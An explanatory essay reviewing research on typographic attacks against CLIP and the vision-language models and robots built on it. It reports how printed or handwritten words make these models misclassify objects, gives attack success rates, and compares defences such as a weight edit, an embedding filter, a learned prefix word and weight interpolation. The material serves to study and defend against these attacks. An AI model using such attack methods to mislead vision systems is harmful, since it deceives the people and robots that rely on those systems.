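In 2005, neuroscientists described cells in the human brain that responded to a particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar units in CLIP. One unit in a CLIP ResNet responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, and the word "spider". The paper compares this unit with one in an older image classifier that responds to faces in photographs but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

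The researchers examined the final convolutional layer of four CLIP models. In a sample of 50 units, they could interpret 76% (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not yet interpret the remaining 6%. The 76% includes any unit whose behaviour they could describe, whether or not it combines pictures and words.

Many units respond to related ideas as well as to names. A unit for yellow things responds to the words "banana" and "lemon", and one for piggy banks responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. The same unit activates for a picture of a thing and for its written name, so later steps in the network cannot distinguish the two from that unit alone. Goh and colleagues therefore suspected that handwriting might be enough to change CLIP's classifications.

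OpenAI researchers put false labels on everyday objects, and CLIP's predicted class often changed. For example, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an "iPod". The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reproduces this example. To measure the effect on a larger scale, the researchers printed a short text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it made the target class CLIP's top prediction.

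| Added text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Without added text, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly. The most successful attacks reached a 97% success rate. Only one of the four texts in the table is part of its target class's name, so the effect depends on the text's meaning as well as its spelling.

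The rates in the table are for linear probes, simple classifiers trained on CLIP's features, so the weakness doesn't come from comparing images with class descriptions. The attacks also worked in zero-shot classification. But the researchers had searched for effective texts by looking at what activated particular units and by trying short class names, so an average word would probably succeed less often.

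CLIP may also have recognized the apple even when it predicts "iPod". The photograph shows both an apple and the word "iPod", but the classifier can return only one class. The embedding may still contain information about the apple. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that users can instruct to represent either the object or the text. For anyone who relies on CLIP's predicted class, though, the answer is still wrong.

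### Why CLIP learned to read

CLIP learns to match each image in a batch with its own caption. If a photograph shows a shop with "Bakery" over the door and its caption mentions a bakery, the letters identify the right caption at least as well as the bread in the window does. Text on signs, book covers and packages usually names what it is attached to, so reading it is a good strategy on web images, but it fails when somebody attaches a false label.

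Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions repeat the text in their images. A text-recognition program found text in 54.6% of the images in LAION-2B, a public dataset of about two billion captioned web images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near matches, which allow for misread letters.

They then erased the text from images by filling it in from the surroundings, and compared CLIP's similarity scores before and after. For images with text, the average similarity to the caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Filling in areas where other images had text lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the loss came from the missing words rather than the damage to the picture. Erasing only the words that also appeared in the caption lowered the score almost as far, to 0.299.

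LAION-2B probably contains more matching text than the web as a whole, because its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs with a similarity below 0.28. Pairs in which the caption repeats the image's text tend to score higher, so they were more likely to be kept. The counts therefore illustrate how the bias can spread from one model to the training data of the next. OpenAI trained CLIP on a different dataset, so the counts don't measure how much matching text was in the original CLIP's training data.

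Lin and colleagues found better evidence for the cause by training new CLIP models on parts of LAION-2B, selected by how much the captions overlapped with the text in the images. Models trained on captions that repeated the image text became good at spotting words but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks. So such captions are enough to produce the bias, and they can make it stronger than in the released CLIP models, which recognize objects well when no misleading text is present.

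### Mapping "iPod" to a blank sheet

For their edit, Santurkar and colleagues used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They photographed six household objects (a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet tissue, a vase and a wine bottle) against a plain background. They photographed each object again with a blank piece of paper attached, and once more with "iPod" handwritten on the paper. CLIP classified the objects correctly with the blank paper but consistently misclassified them with the word. The blank-paper photos rule out the possibility that the paper itself, or the part of the object it covered, caused the errors.

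The edit works like the snow edit and uses a single exemplar. It pairs an image containing the word "iPod" with a version in which a white mask covers the word. The optimizer changes the last convolution so that the features of the image with the word produce the output that the network gives for the masked version. The researchers tried two exemplars separately: a real photograph of the teapot with the handwritten paper, and an ImageNet photograph of a can opener with the word pasted on in type.

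With either exemplar, the edit corrected all the errors the attack caused. The can opener is the harder case because it isn't one of the six test objects, and the edit also had to carry over from typed letters to handwriting. With the teapot exemplar, at most five of the six objects were new.

Local fine-tuning on the same exemplar corrected only some of the errors. Global fine-tuning corrected most of them, but only with carefully chosen settings, and it had two side effects:

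- The model began to associate "iPod" with "teapot", the class of the training example, and gave that label to other objects.
- Its accuracy on ordinary photographs of iPods fell significantly.

Both side effects fit the earlier objection that labels specify a rule only indirectly. Training on labels can reduce the error by making the word count as evidence for a teapot, or by lowering the score for "iPod" on every image. The edit matches features instead of labels, so raising the teapot score does not in itself reduce its error.

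Santurkar and colleagues report that the edit did not substantially reduce accuracy on clean images, including those of iPods. The edit changed weights in the part of the network where Goh and colleagues found units that respond to both objects and words. The word "iPod" and a picture of the device may produce similar features there, so an edit that made the word's features resemble those of blank paper could easily have done the same to the device's. The test included only 50 photographs of iPods, so it could have missed a small loss of accuracy on them.

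### What six objects leave open

Six photographs are too few to establish a success rate. Even if the objects were a random sample, six corrections out of six would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 61%, at the 95% confidence level. The conditions also varied little, since the researchers photographed all the objects against a plain background, with one piece of paper and the same word. They edited only one version of CLIP, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a vision transformer, which has no comparable convolution near its output.

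A more important gap is that the test included no word other than "iPod". An edit that made CLIP ignore only "iPod" would pass, and so would one that made it ignore all writing on white paper. If the edit affects only one word, a user has to repeat it for every word that might appear on a label, including words like "trash" that are not part of the target's name. If it affects all writing, it protects against more attacks but also stops CLIP from using true labels, such as the name on a shop.

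A rank-one edit has no sharp boundary. Other handwritten words on white paper probably share part of the edited direction with "iPod", so they would lose part of their effect too. "Radio" might lose more than "pizza", because its meaning is closer to "iPod". Photographs of objects with various words on them could test this guess.

### How vulnerable CLIP and its successors are in 2025 and 2026

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with a sticky note bearing an unrelated English word. Nine people took the photographs, indoors and outdoors, covering 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers made a clean version of each picture by painting over the writing in the colour of the note, and a synthetic version by putting the same word back in type.

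They tested 99 CLIP-type image encoders by checking whether each image's embedding was closer to the name of the object or to the word on the note. They also tested vision-language models, which pass an encoder's output to a large language model that answers questions about the image. These models had to choose between the same two options. Guessing would give 50%, so a score below that means the model usually chose the written word.

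| Model | Clean note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 97.76% | 36.61% | 22.39% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.22% | 33.85% | 26.44% |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 (trained on LAION-2B) | 98.71% | 69.16% | 52.28% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% | 61.45% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% | 85.11% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% | 64.80% |
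| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% |

The ResNet-50 in the first row is the unedited version of the model that Santurkar and colleagues changed. It chose the word's label over the object's in 63% of cases when the picture contained a handwritten word. Across all 99 encoders, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 with typed words.

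That average drop would be larger without the 13 encoders trained on small and medium-sized collections of web images, whose accuracy changed by less than two points when the handwriting appeared. These encoders shouldn't be called robust, because half of them recognized only 73% to 76% of the objects in the clean pictures, and they had probably not learned to recognize written words well enough to be misled by them.

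Training data also made a large difference among better encoders. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one vision transformer trained on different selections from the same pool of web data. The version trained on unfiltered data scored 88.72% on the handwritten notes, while the version trained only on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as similar scored 71.15%. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that such filtering favours images containing text that matches their captions.

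Encoders that divide the image into smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because smaller patches make letters easier to resolve. Larger notes also did more harm. Encoder size showed no clear relation to accuracy. SigLIP, which uses a different training loss, did better than CLIP, but the version in the table still lost almost 18 points.

Among the vision-language models, the LLaVA results are the most informative because all the versions that Westerhoff and colleagues tested use the OpenAI encoder in the second row of the table. This encoder alone chose the right object in only 34% of the pictures, but the largest LLaVA scored 85%. The encoder must therefore preserve much of the information about the object, even when its final embedding is closer to the word than to the object. This supports the view that CLIP represents both, though vision-language models often use the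 features of all the patches instead of the single embedding.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can compensate for a weak encoder. One exception is Gemma 3, whose 12B version did worse than its 4B version (52% against 58%). The best scores came from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but their encoders and sizes are not public, so we cannot attribute their results to size alone. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may perform differently.

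Adding a prompt instruction not to be misled by typographic attacks made little difference. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that was far more robust on its own (75% against 34%) lowered the combined model's score from 55% to 45%. This test covered only one replacement encoder, with a small language model and untuned training settings, so a more careful combination might do better.

Researchers still treated the problem as unsolved in 2026. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe it in CLIP encoders and the vision-language models built on them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies it in household robots, which often use CLIP encoders to find the object a person asks for. Some newer robot models use SigLIP instead of CLIP, but the paper notes that this does not remove the vulnerability.

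## Removing written words from CLIP's embeddings without changing its weights

The "iPod" edit changed weights inside CLIP's image encoder and was tested on a single word. Two later methods leave both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and target written words in general. One filters the finished embeddings to remove most of the information about letters, and the other adds an invented word to the class descriptions. For classification, both groups of researchers used ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer and whose embeddings have 512 numbers.

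### Spelling and meaning in CLIP's embeddings

A filter can work only if the embedding represents a word's spelling separately from the appearance of the thing the word names. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) reports two tests of this, whose results seem at first to conflict.

In one test, they used only the image encoder. They printed each class name on a white background, embedded these pictures, and matched every test photograph to the word picture with the closest embedding. A photograph of a playground should match the picture of the word "playground". This gave the right class for 15.58% of the photographs in Places365 and 10.58% in ImageNet. Chance would give about 0.3% and 0.1%, while ordinary text descriptions gave 37.25% and 56.72%. The encoder weakly relates a printed word to what it names. Some of the Places365 matches may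 instead come from signs in the photographs that show the same word.

The other test used 20,000 English words and 20,000 strings of random letters, each presented both as a picture and as text. Given a picture, CLIP had to find the matching text among 20,000 candidates. It succeeded for 76.38% of the real words and 61.77% of the nonsense strings, which had probably never appeared in its training images. CLIP can therefore recognize spellings that have no meaning, although it does better with familiar words.

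Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, borrowed a test from psychology in which people take longer to categorize a picture when a word printed across it belongs to a similar category. They printed 150 category words across each of 274 images. When the printed word was among the possible answers, it changed CLIP's answer in 73.97% of cases for specific categories such as "dog" and 92.77% for broad ones such as "animal". But the images whose answer changed were no closer in meaning to the printed word than those whose answer didn't. The researchers take this as a sign that the image encoder represents written words separately from pictures of things.

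That conclusion is hard to fully reconcile with the unit that responds to both Spider-Man and the word "spider", or with the 15.58% above. I think CLIP's representations of written words and objects most likely overlap in part. If so, a filter that removes the letters will also remove some information about objects.

### How the filter works

The filter is a matrix W that multiplies image and text embeddings alike. Here is an invented example with only four numbers per embedding:

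| | Looks like an apple | Looks like an iPod | Spelling "apple" | Spelling "iPod" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of an apple with an "iPod" note | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Text "apple" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Text "iPod" | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Multiplying the entries column by column and adding the products gives the photo a similarity of 0.42 to "apple" and 0.56 to "iPod", so CLIP predicts "iPod". If W keeps only the first two columns, the similarities become 0.42 and 0, and CLIP predicts "apple".

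Training has to find the directions that represent spelling in a real CLIP embedding, because no single position does. Materzyńska and colleagues built the training data from ImageNet photographs. Each item has five parts: a photograph, its class label as text, a string of letters as text, a picture of that string on a white background, and the photograph with the string printed on it. The string is an English word in half the items and random letters in the other half.

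Six losses compare pairs of these parts, in the same contrastive way that CLIP's own training does. Three of them are low if the filtered embeddings ignore writing. They match the photograph with its label, and the photograph with the string on it with both the label and the plain photograph. Call their sum L_look. The other three are low if the filtered embeddings preserve writing. They match the picture of the string with its text, and the photograph with the string on it with both of these. Call their sum L_read. The "forget to spell" filter minimizes

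L_look − L_read + γ · ‖I − WWᵀ‖

and the "learn to spell" filter minimizes

L_read − L_look + γ · ‖I − WWᵀ‖

where I is the identity matrix and γ is 0.5. The final version of each filter uses only four of the six losses.

The last term is small when the rows of W have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Such a matrix keeps some directions of the embedding space without stretching them and drops the rest. When the researchers trained the "forget to spell" filter without this term, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 12.89%.

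The term is also why W has to reduce the number of dimensions in the embedding. A 512×512 matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 can only rotate or reflect the space, which leaves every similarity unchanged. For "learn to spell", the researchers tried sizes from 32 to 512 dimensions in steps of 32. Accuracy on nonsense strings was highest at 64 dimensions and fell steadily in both directions. They infer that 64 dimensions are enough to encode CLIP's ability to recognize written text. For "forget to spell", 256 dimensions worked best for matching a photograph with a string printed on it to the same photograph without the string.

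The final "learn to spell" filter raised the share of photographs matched with the English word printed on them from 62.57% to 90.30%, while accuracy at naming the objects fell to 0.19%. The filter can therefore extract the writing from an embedding with very little information about the objects. A 128-dimensional version also picked the right word from a list of 1,000 for 67.67% of cropped photographs of real words, close to the full embedding's 69.43%.

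The two filters do not divide the embedding into complementary parts. The researchers trained them separately, and the losses don't force the 64 directions to be perpendicular to the 256. At least 192 of the original 512 dimensions lie outside both.

### What the filter removes besides words

Removing the writing had greater drawbacks than extracting it. The table shows the final "forget to spell" filter's results on validation photographs with random words or letters printed on them.

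| Test | CLIP | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 56.72% | 50.37% |
| Classifying them with a string printed on them | 33.04% | 40.62% |
| Matching pictures of English words to their text | 76.27% | 1.39% |

The filter removes nearly all of the reading ability, and a printed string lowers accuracy by about 10 points instead of 24. Some of the remaining 10 points may come from letters that hide part of the object, which no filter could undo. But the filter lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs by 6.35 points. By these figures, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 46% of the images have misleading text.

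Another version, trained with only the three losses in L_look, did better on both kinds of photograph (51.52% and 41.39%), but it still matched 8.47% of the word pictures. The researchers chose the version that removed more of the reading. That choice suits a study of whether spelling is separable, but someone who only wants a better classifier would choose the other version. Another option, which the published comparisons don't include, would be to remove just the 64 reading directions and keep the other 448. This might preserve more detail about objects, or it might leave enough traces of the letters for attacks to succeed.

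The researchers also photographed 20 objects with 8 misleading labels, 180 pictures in all. CLIP named the right object in 49.4% of them, and the filter raised this to 77.2%. The filter was trained only on digitally added text, so this improvement shows that it generalized to real labels. The gain of nearly 28 points is much larger than the 7.58 points on ImageNet, probably because the photograph test had far fewer classes, so the loss of visual detail mattered less.

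Later tests were less favourable. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, applied the published filter to two other collections of photographs with misleading labels. Accuracy rose from 50.00% to 55.45% on 110 photographs and from 47.20% to 57.60% on 1,000. On ten datasets of ordinary images, the filter lowered average accuracy from 61.55% to 49.50%. On photographs of food, accuracy fell from 84.14% to 55.01%.

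When Azuma and Matsui printed wrong class names on photographs, the filtered model did worse than plain CLIP on both food (43.41% against 56.27%) and car models (15.79% against 21.02%), although the filter was meant to help with such images. Its training on ImageNet determined which directions it kept, and it apparently dropped some that distinguish one dish from another. With cars, the filter may also have removed useful information from the badges, which are writing too and usually correct.

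### Words in generated images

Materzyńska and colleagues also tested the filters by generating images with VQGAN. An optimizer adjusted the image generator's latent code to bring the image's CLIP embedding as close as possible to the prompt's. With plain CLIP embeddings, the prompt "peas" produced a picture of both peas and letters from the word.

The researchers generated images for 1,000 English words and 1,000 nonsense strings, with and without each filter, and ran a text-recognition program on the images. They counted a detection if the word filled more than 10% of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt. The "learn to spell" filter raised the detection rate by 25.43 percentage points over plain CLIP. The rate for "forget to spell" was close to zero, 54.92 points below the rate for "learn to spell".

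With the "forget to spell" filter, the images still had textures like writing, but these looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet. The program checked for letters from the prompt, so a rate near zero means those letters were gone, though the images could still contain text-like textures.

### An invented word before the class name

Azuma and Matsui wanted a defence that would preserve more of CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images. Their method, Defense-Prefix, changes only the class descriptions. It inserts an invented word, [DP], before the class name, so "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". CLIP's text encoder represents each word of its input as a vector, and training adjusts only the vector for [DP], leaving both encoders unchanged.

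The training data come from 100 ImageNet classes. Each photograph appears once unaltered and once with the name of a wrong class printed on it. Two losses pull the vector in different directions:

defense loss = −log p(correct class), for the altered photograph, using descriptions with the prefix

identity loss = KL(p without prefix ‖ p with prefix), for the unaltered photograph

The letter p stands for the probabilities CLIP assigns to the classes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 if they are equal. The defense loss is lower when CLIP favors the right answer despite the misleading word. The identity loss keeps the prefix from changing CLIP's predictions when no misleading word is present. Training minimizes the defense loss plus three times the identity loss.

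The identity loss matters most for ordinary images. Average accuracy on the ten datasets was 61.55% for CLIP, 60.91% with the full method, and 55.43% when the researchers trained the prefix without the identity loss. Even with the identity loss, accuracy fell more on some datasets than on average. On photographs of textures, it fell from 44.57% to 40.64%.

The next table compares the two methods. The second column covers the same ten datasets with wrong class names printed on the images, and the third is the average over the three collections of real photographs.

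| Method | Ordinary images | Printed class names | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| "Forget to spell" filter | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |

On the real photographs, the two methods are nearly tied. The average gives each collection equal weight, although one has 1,000 pictures and the others have 171 and 110. Across all 1,281 photographs, the prefix gets only three more right than the filter, judging by the percentages. The prefix does better in the other two columns. It keeps nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images, and it generalized from 100 ImageNet classes to datasets of food, flowers and aircraft. With the prefix, a printed class name still lowers accuracy by almost 17 points, compared with 27 for plain CLIP.

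Azuma and Matsui tried several variations:

- Placing the prefix at the end of the description instead of before the class name lowered accuracy on real photographs to 55.69%. Placing it at the beginning made little difference (63.11%).
- Two prefix words did somewhat worse than one. Three did much worse, with 47.3% on ordinary images and 34.23% on printed class names, slightly below unprotected CLIP. Perhaps the extra freedom led to overfitting on the 100 training classes.
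- Training with the identity loss alone gave 51.16% on real photographs. This is over four points better than plain CLIP, even though such a prefix learns nothing about attacks, so differences of a few points on these photographs may not mean much.

Because the prefix is only added to the text, it also works in other systems that use CLIP's text encoder. The researchers tested it on RegionCLIP, which finds and names objects in pictures and uses a fine-tuned version of CLIP's image encoder. They printed words inside the outlines of objects and gave the system the correct outlines. The prefix raised its score on the COCO dataset from 25.0 to 41.0, while the score on unaltered pictures hardly changed (65.5 and 65.6). When RegionCLIP had to find the objects itself, the score rose less, from 11.0 to 14.4.

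Liu, Ye and colleagues found in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) that the prefix also helps larger CLIP models, but less on average than their own method, which acts inside the image encoder.

### Editing a rule or changing how CLIP's output is used

Neither method rewrites a layer, so it is debatable whether they edit a learned rule. The difference between them is also smaller than it looks. Let x be the embedding of an image and y the embedding of a class description. With the filter, their similarity depends on

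(Wx)·(Wy) = x·(WᵀWy)

Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of Wx and Wy. The length of Wx is the same for every class, so it can't affect which class scores highest, and one can compute the length of Wy in advance. One could therefore get the same predictions by leaving the image embeddings unchanged and replacing each class vector y with WᵀWy divided by the length of Wy. In zero-shot classification, then, the filter and the prefix both amount to a new set of class vectors. Users of the filter don't have to update stored image embeddings for this kind of classification, contrary to Azuma and Matsui's objection.

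One could also turn the filter into a weight edit. Both encoders of ViT-B/32 end by multiplying their features by a matrix, and multiplying that matrix by W would build the filter into the model, so the filter can be applied with or without changing the weights.

More importantly, the prefix leaves the image embedding unchanged, so a program that searches for similar images by comparing their embeddings gets no protection from it. The misleading word can still be recovered from the embedding. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this without any training in *CLIP in Mirror* (2024), by comparing each picture's embedding with that of its mirror image, in which objects stay recognizable but most words turn into nonsense. Isolating what changed raised CLIP's accuracy at identifying the written words from 39.32% to 73.95%.

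*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combines the prefix with a method that suppresses text-related features in the image encoder. On the photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues collected, accuracy was 83% with the prefix alone and 88% with both. The improvement fits the view that the prefix leaves misleading information in the image embedding for another method to remove. But on the collection of 1,000 photographs, the combination did no better than the prefix alone.

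Whether these methods edit a learned rule depends on which output is considered. Both methods weaken the rule that a written word raises the score of the thing it names when CLIP predicts a class, and the tests cover far more words than "iPod". The prefix leaves the rule fully intact in the image embedding. Methods such as *Dyslexify* (2025) instead suppress the parts of the encoder that pass on the text.

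Leaving the encoder intact also lets users omit the prefix when they want CLIP to read shop signs. But they have to know beforehand whether the writing in a batch of images is likely to help or mislead.

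## Patching CLIP by mixing its old and fine-tuned weights

The filter and the prefix both leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) instead retrained the whole image encoder, then undid part of the change by mixing the new weights with the original ones. Their method, PAINT ("patching with interpolation"), can be applied to any classification task on which CLIP does badly. They tested it on typographic attacks, among other cases.

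### Fine-tuning, then going part of the way back

Fine-tuning usually adds a new final layer with one row of weights per class. CLIP doesn't need one, because the text embeddings of the class descriptions can serve as the rows. Ilharco and colleagues computed these embeddings once and kept them fixed while they trained the image encoder. On three datasets, training the final layer as well made almost no difference to accuracy. Because the text encoder is unchanged, the fine-tuned model can still use any list of classes described in words, including ones the fine-tuning did not cover.

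The researchers then averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ_patch = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new

The mixture is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1. To choose α, the researchers tested the mixtures on held-out images from two tasks, the one they wanted to fix and one they wanted to preserve, usually ImageNet, and kept the α with the highest average accuracy. The patched model is no larger or slower than the original. Training a ViT-L/14, the largest model they used, from scratch takes about 10,000 times as much computing as patching it.

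The table shows what happened when they patched a ViT-B/16 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| α | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.2 | 95.8% | 68.0% |
| 0.4 | 99.3% | 67.2% |
| Close to 1 | 99.7% | About 57% |

One fifth of the weight change brought more than nine tenths of the improvement on digits, and cost 0.3 points on ImageNet.

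### Why averaging weights can fail

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good networks can be useless. Take a tiny network with two hidden units that computes

f(x) = max(0, a₁x) + max(0, a₂x)

With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, the output is the absolute value of x. Setting a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 1 gives the same output, since the two units have only swapped places. But averaging the two sets of weights gives a₁ = a₂ = 0, so the output is 0 for every x.

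Networks trained separately can differ in this way, but a fine-tuned network starts from the original's weights, so its units are more likely to keep their roles. Ilharco and colleagues cite earlier findings that averaging works when two networks share a starting point or part of their training. Researchers call it linear mode connectivity when accuracy doesn't drop along the straight line between two sets of weights. A shared start doesn't guarantee this. In an earlier study of ResNets, the path between models for two different tasks sometimes had to curve to stay accurate on both. Ilharco and colleagues speculate that the straight line works for CLIP because of its large training set and its transformer architecture.

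Connectivity also doesn't explain why a small α works so well. Part of the reason is probably that accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. Suppose scores change in proportion to α, which is roughly true when the weights move little. Say the correct class for a digit trails by 1 point, and full fine-tuning would raise it by 10 relative to the leading class. The prediction becomes correct once α passes 0.1. If the correct class for an ImageNet photograph leads by 5 points and full fine-tuning would lower it by 6 relative to the runner-up, the prediction stays correct until α reaches about 0.83. Any α between those two values classifies both images correctly.

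Mixing gives about the same trade-offs between the two tasks as other ways of limiting fine-tuning, but it needs only one training run. Ilharco and colleagues also tried stopping the training early, penalizing distance from the original weights, and using smaller learning rates. With these methods, each new trade-off required another training run.

### Nine tasks, and what ImageNet misses

The main experiment used nine datasets on which a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features beat zero-shot CLIP by more than 10 percentage points. The images include digits, house numbers, traffic signs, satellite pictures, textures and car models. Patching a ViT-L/14 on each dataset separately raised accuracy on that dataset by 15 to 60 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

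PAINT can change every weight in the image encoder, but by this measure the model's behaviour changes only narrowly. Bau and colleagues kept the change narrow by updating a single layer and restricting the direction of that update. PAINT instead limits how far the weights move, and sets that distance by checking the model's behaviour, so the method itself does not protect tasks left out of those checks.

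In the published results for ViT-L/14 patched on German traffic signs, the mixture that classified 98.7% of the signs correctly lost less than half a point on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from about 78% to 71.7%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 91.2%, so the number of errors roughly doubled. A mixture with a smaller α avoided most of the loss on CIFAR-100, scoring 75.8% there and 97.0% on traffic signs.

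Ilharco and colleagues report that PAINT gives similar results whichever task it is meant to preserve. That holds for averages over the nine patches, but someone who patched CLIP to recognize traffic signs and checked only ImageNet could easily miss the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100.

### Small models and ResNets

Smaller models lose more of their old abilities when fine-tuned. After almost complete fine-tuning on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ImageNet accuracy fell from about 63% to 49% for ViT-B/32, but only from about 76% to 71% for ViT-L/14. The larger models' weights and features also stayed closer to the originals. The researchers suggest that a large model's weights need to change less to fit new data.

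ResNets were harder to patch than vision transformers of similar size, although larger ResNets did better than smaller ones. This complicates any comparison with the "iPod" edit, which Santurkar and colleagues made in a ResNet-50. Ilharco and colleagues did not compare PAINT with that edit.

### Typographic attacks as a task to patch

To patch CLIP against misleading text, Ilharco and colleagues made training images from SUN397, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. A program printed the name of a wrong class, chosen at random from the other 396, on each photograph, while the correct answer remained the scene shown. The program varied the text's position, chose among three fonts and eight colours, set the size between 20 and 40 points, and outlined the letters in a second colour to keep them legible.

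The test used 110 real photographs, each showing an object with a handwritten sticky note that named a different object. Examples include an artichoke labelled "pineapple", calipers labelled "ruler" and a graphics processor labelled "CPU". None of the objects or written words is a class in SUN397. For each photograph, the model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note.

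Patching improved ViT-L/14's accuracy on these photographs by 41 percentage points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The larger models were easier to fool before patching, but patching also helped them more. Westerhoff and colleagues later found no clear relation between size and accuracy across 99 encoders, so the larger models' greater vulnerability before patching may be specific to the few models tested here.

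The result is good evidence of generalization because the model was trained on whole scenes with typed words but tested on single objects with handwritten ones, and all the test classes were new. The test photographs also contained many different words, whereas the test of the "iPod" edit used only one.

Still, 41 points is only about 45 photographs, and a choice between two answers is easy. A model can choose correctly by lowering the score of whichever class the printed word names, without recognizing the object any better. It may have learned to do this in training, where the printed word was wrong in every image, so the network could reduce its errors by treating a word as evidence against the class it names. Such a model would do worse on a jar of honey labelled "honey". The small loss on ImageNet doesn't rule this out, since most of its photographs probably don't contain the name of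 their class. A test with correct labels would show whether the model does this, but the paper doesn't include one.

Azuma and Matsui later tested PAINT under harder conditions and found much smaller gains. They used the smaller ViT-B/32, made the training images from 100 ImageNet classes, and set α to 0.35. Their models also had to choose among all the objects and written words in a collection, instead of between just two options. On the same 110 photographs, accuracy rose from 50.00% to 58.18%, meaning the model classified nine more photographs correctly. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which condition mattered most.

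In Azuma and Matsui's tests, PAINT gained about 15 points on printed words but only 8 on real photographs, while Defense-Prefix gained about 10 on printed words and 18 on photographs. They conclude that the prefix is more robust to changes in the text's appearance. This is plausible because retraining an image encoder on printed words lets it specialize in printed letters, while a single vector in the text encoder has much less room to specialize.

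Their objection about stored image embeddings does apply to PAINT, though it did not hold for zero-shot classification with the filter. The patched encoder gives each image a new embedding, so anyone with a large searchable collection has to re-embed every image in it.

### Improvements on classes that the patch did not cover

The typographic result is one case of what Ilharco and colleagues call broad transfer, in which patching a model on one task improves its accuracy on another. They studied it by randomly splitting the classes of each of the nine datasets into halves, patching the ViT-L/14 on one half, and testing it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen half rose for all nine datasets, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. For EuroSAT, it rose from 79.9% to 87.2%.

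They also tried eight pairs of related datasets and saw improvements in seven. Patching on house numbers raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.4% to 93.2%, and patching on a large worldwide collection of traffic signs raised accuracy on the German signs from 50.6% to 69.8%. The exception was a pair of satellite datasets, where patching on EuroSAT lowered accuracy on RESISC45 from 71.0% to 69.7%. Patching on RESISC45, however, raised accuracy on EuroSAT by 10.2 points. EuroSAT has only 10 classes and RESISC45 has 45, so perhaps learning to tell ten broad kinds of land apart helps little with finer distinctions.

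To study counting, the researchers patched CLIP on computer-generated pictures of 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects, then tested it on pictures of 3, 7 or 10. Accuracy on these unseen numbers rose from 59% to over 99%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. However, the model only had to choose among 3, 7 and 10. These numbers are far enough apart to distinguish with a rough estimate, so the test doesn't show that the patched model can tell 7 objects from 8 when it has never trained on 7.

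A more varied test used questions about images, each with 18 possible answers. The researchers combined each question with each of its answers to form the text descriptions. Patching raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on this test by 18 points. The training data did not contain 87% of the test's descriptions.

These improvements are unrequested changes in behaviour, so they count as collateral change even though they help. Nobody predicted which pairs would gain, and the researchers say more work is needed to understand when transfer occurs.

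### Several patches in one model

Ilharco and colleagues compared three ways to patch all nine tasks in a single model.

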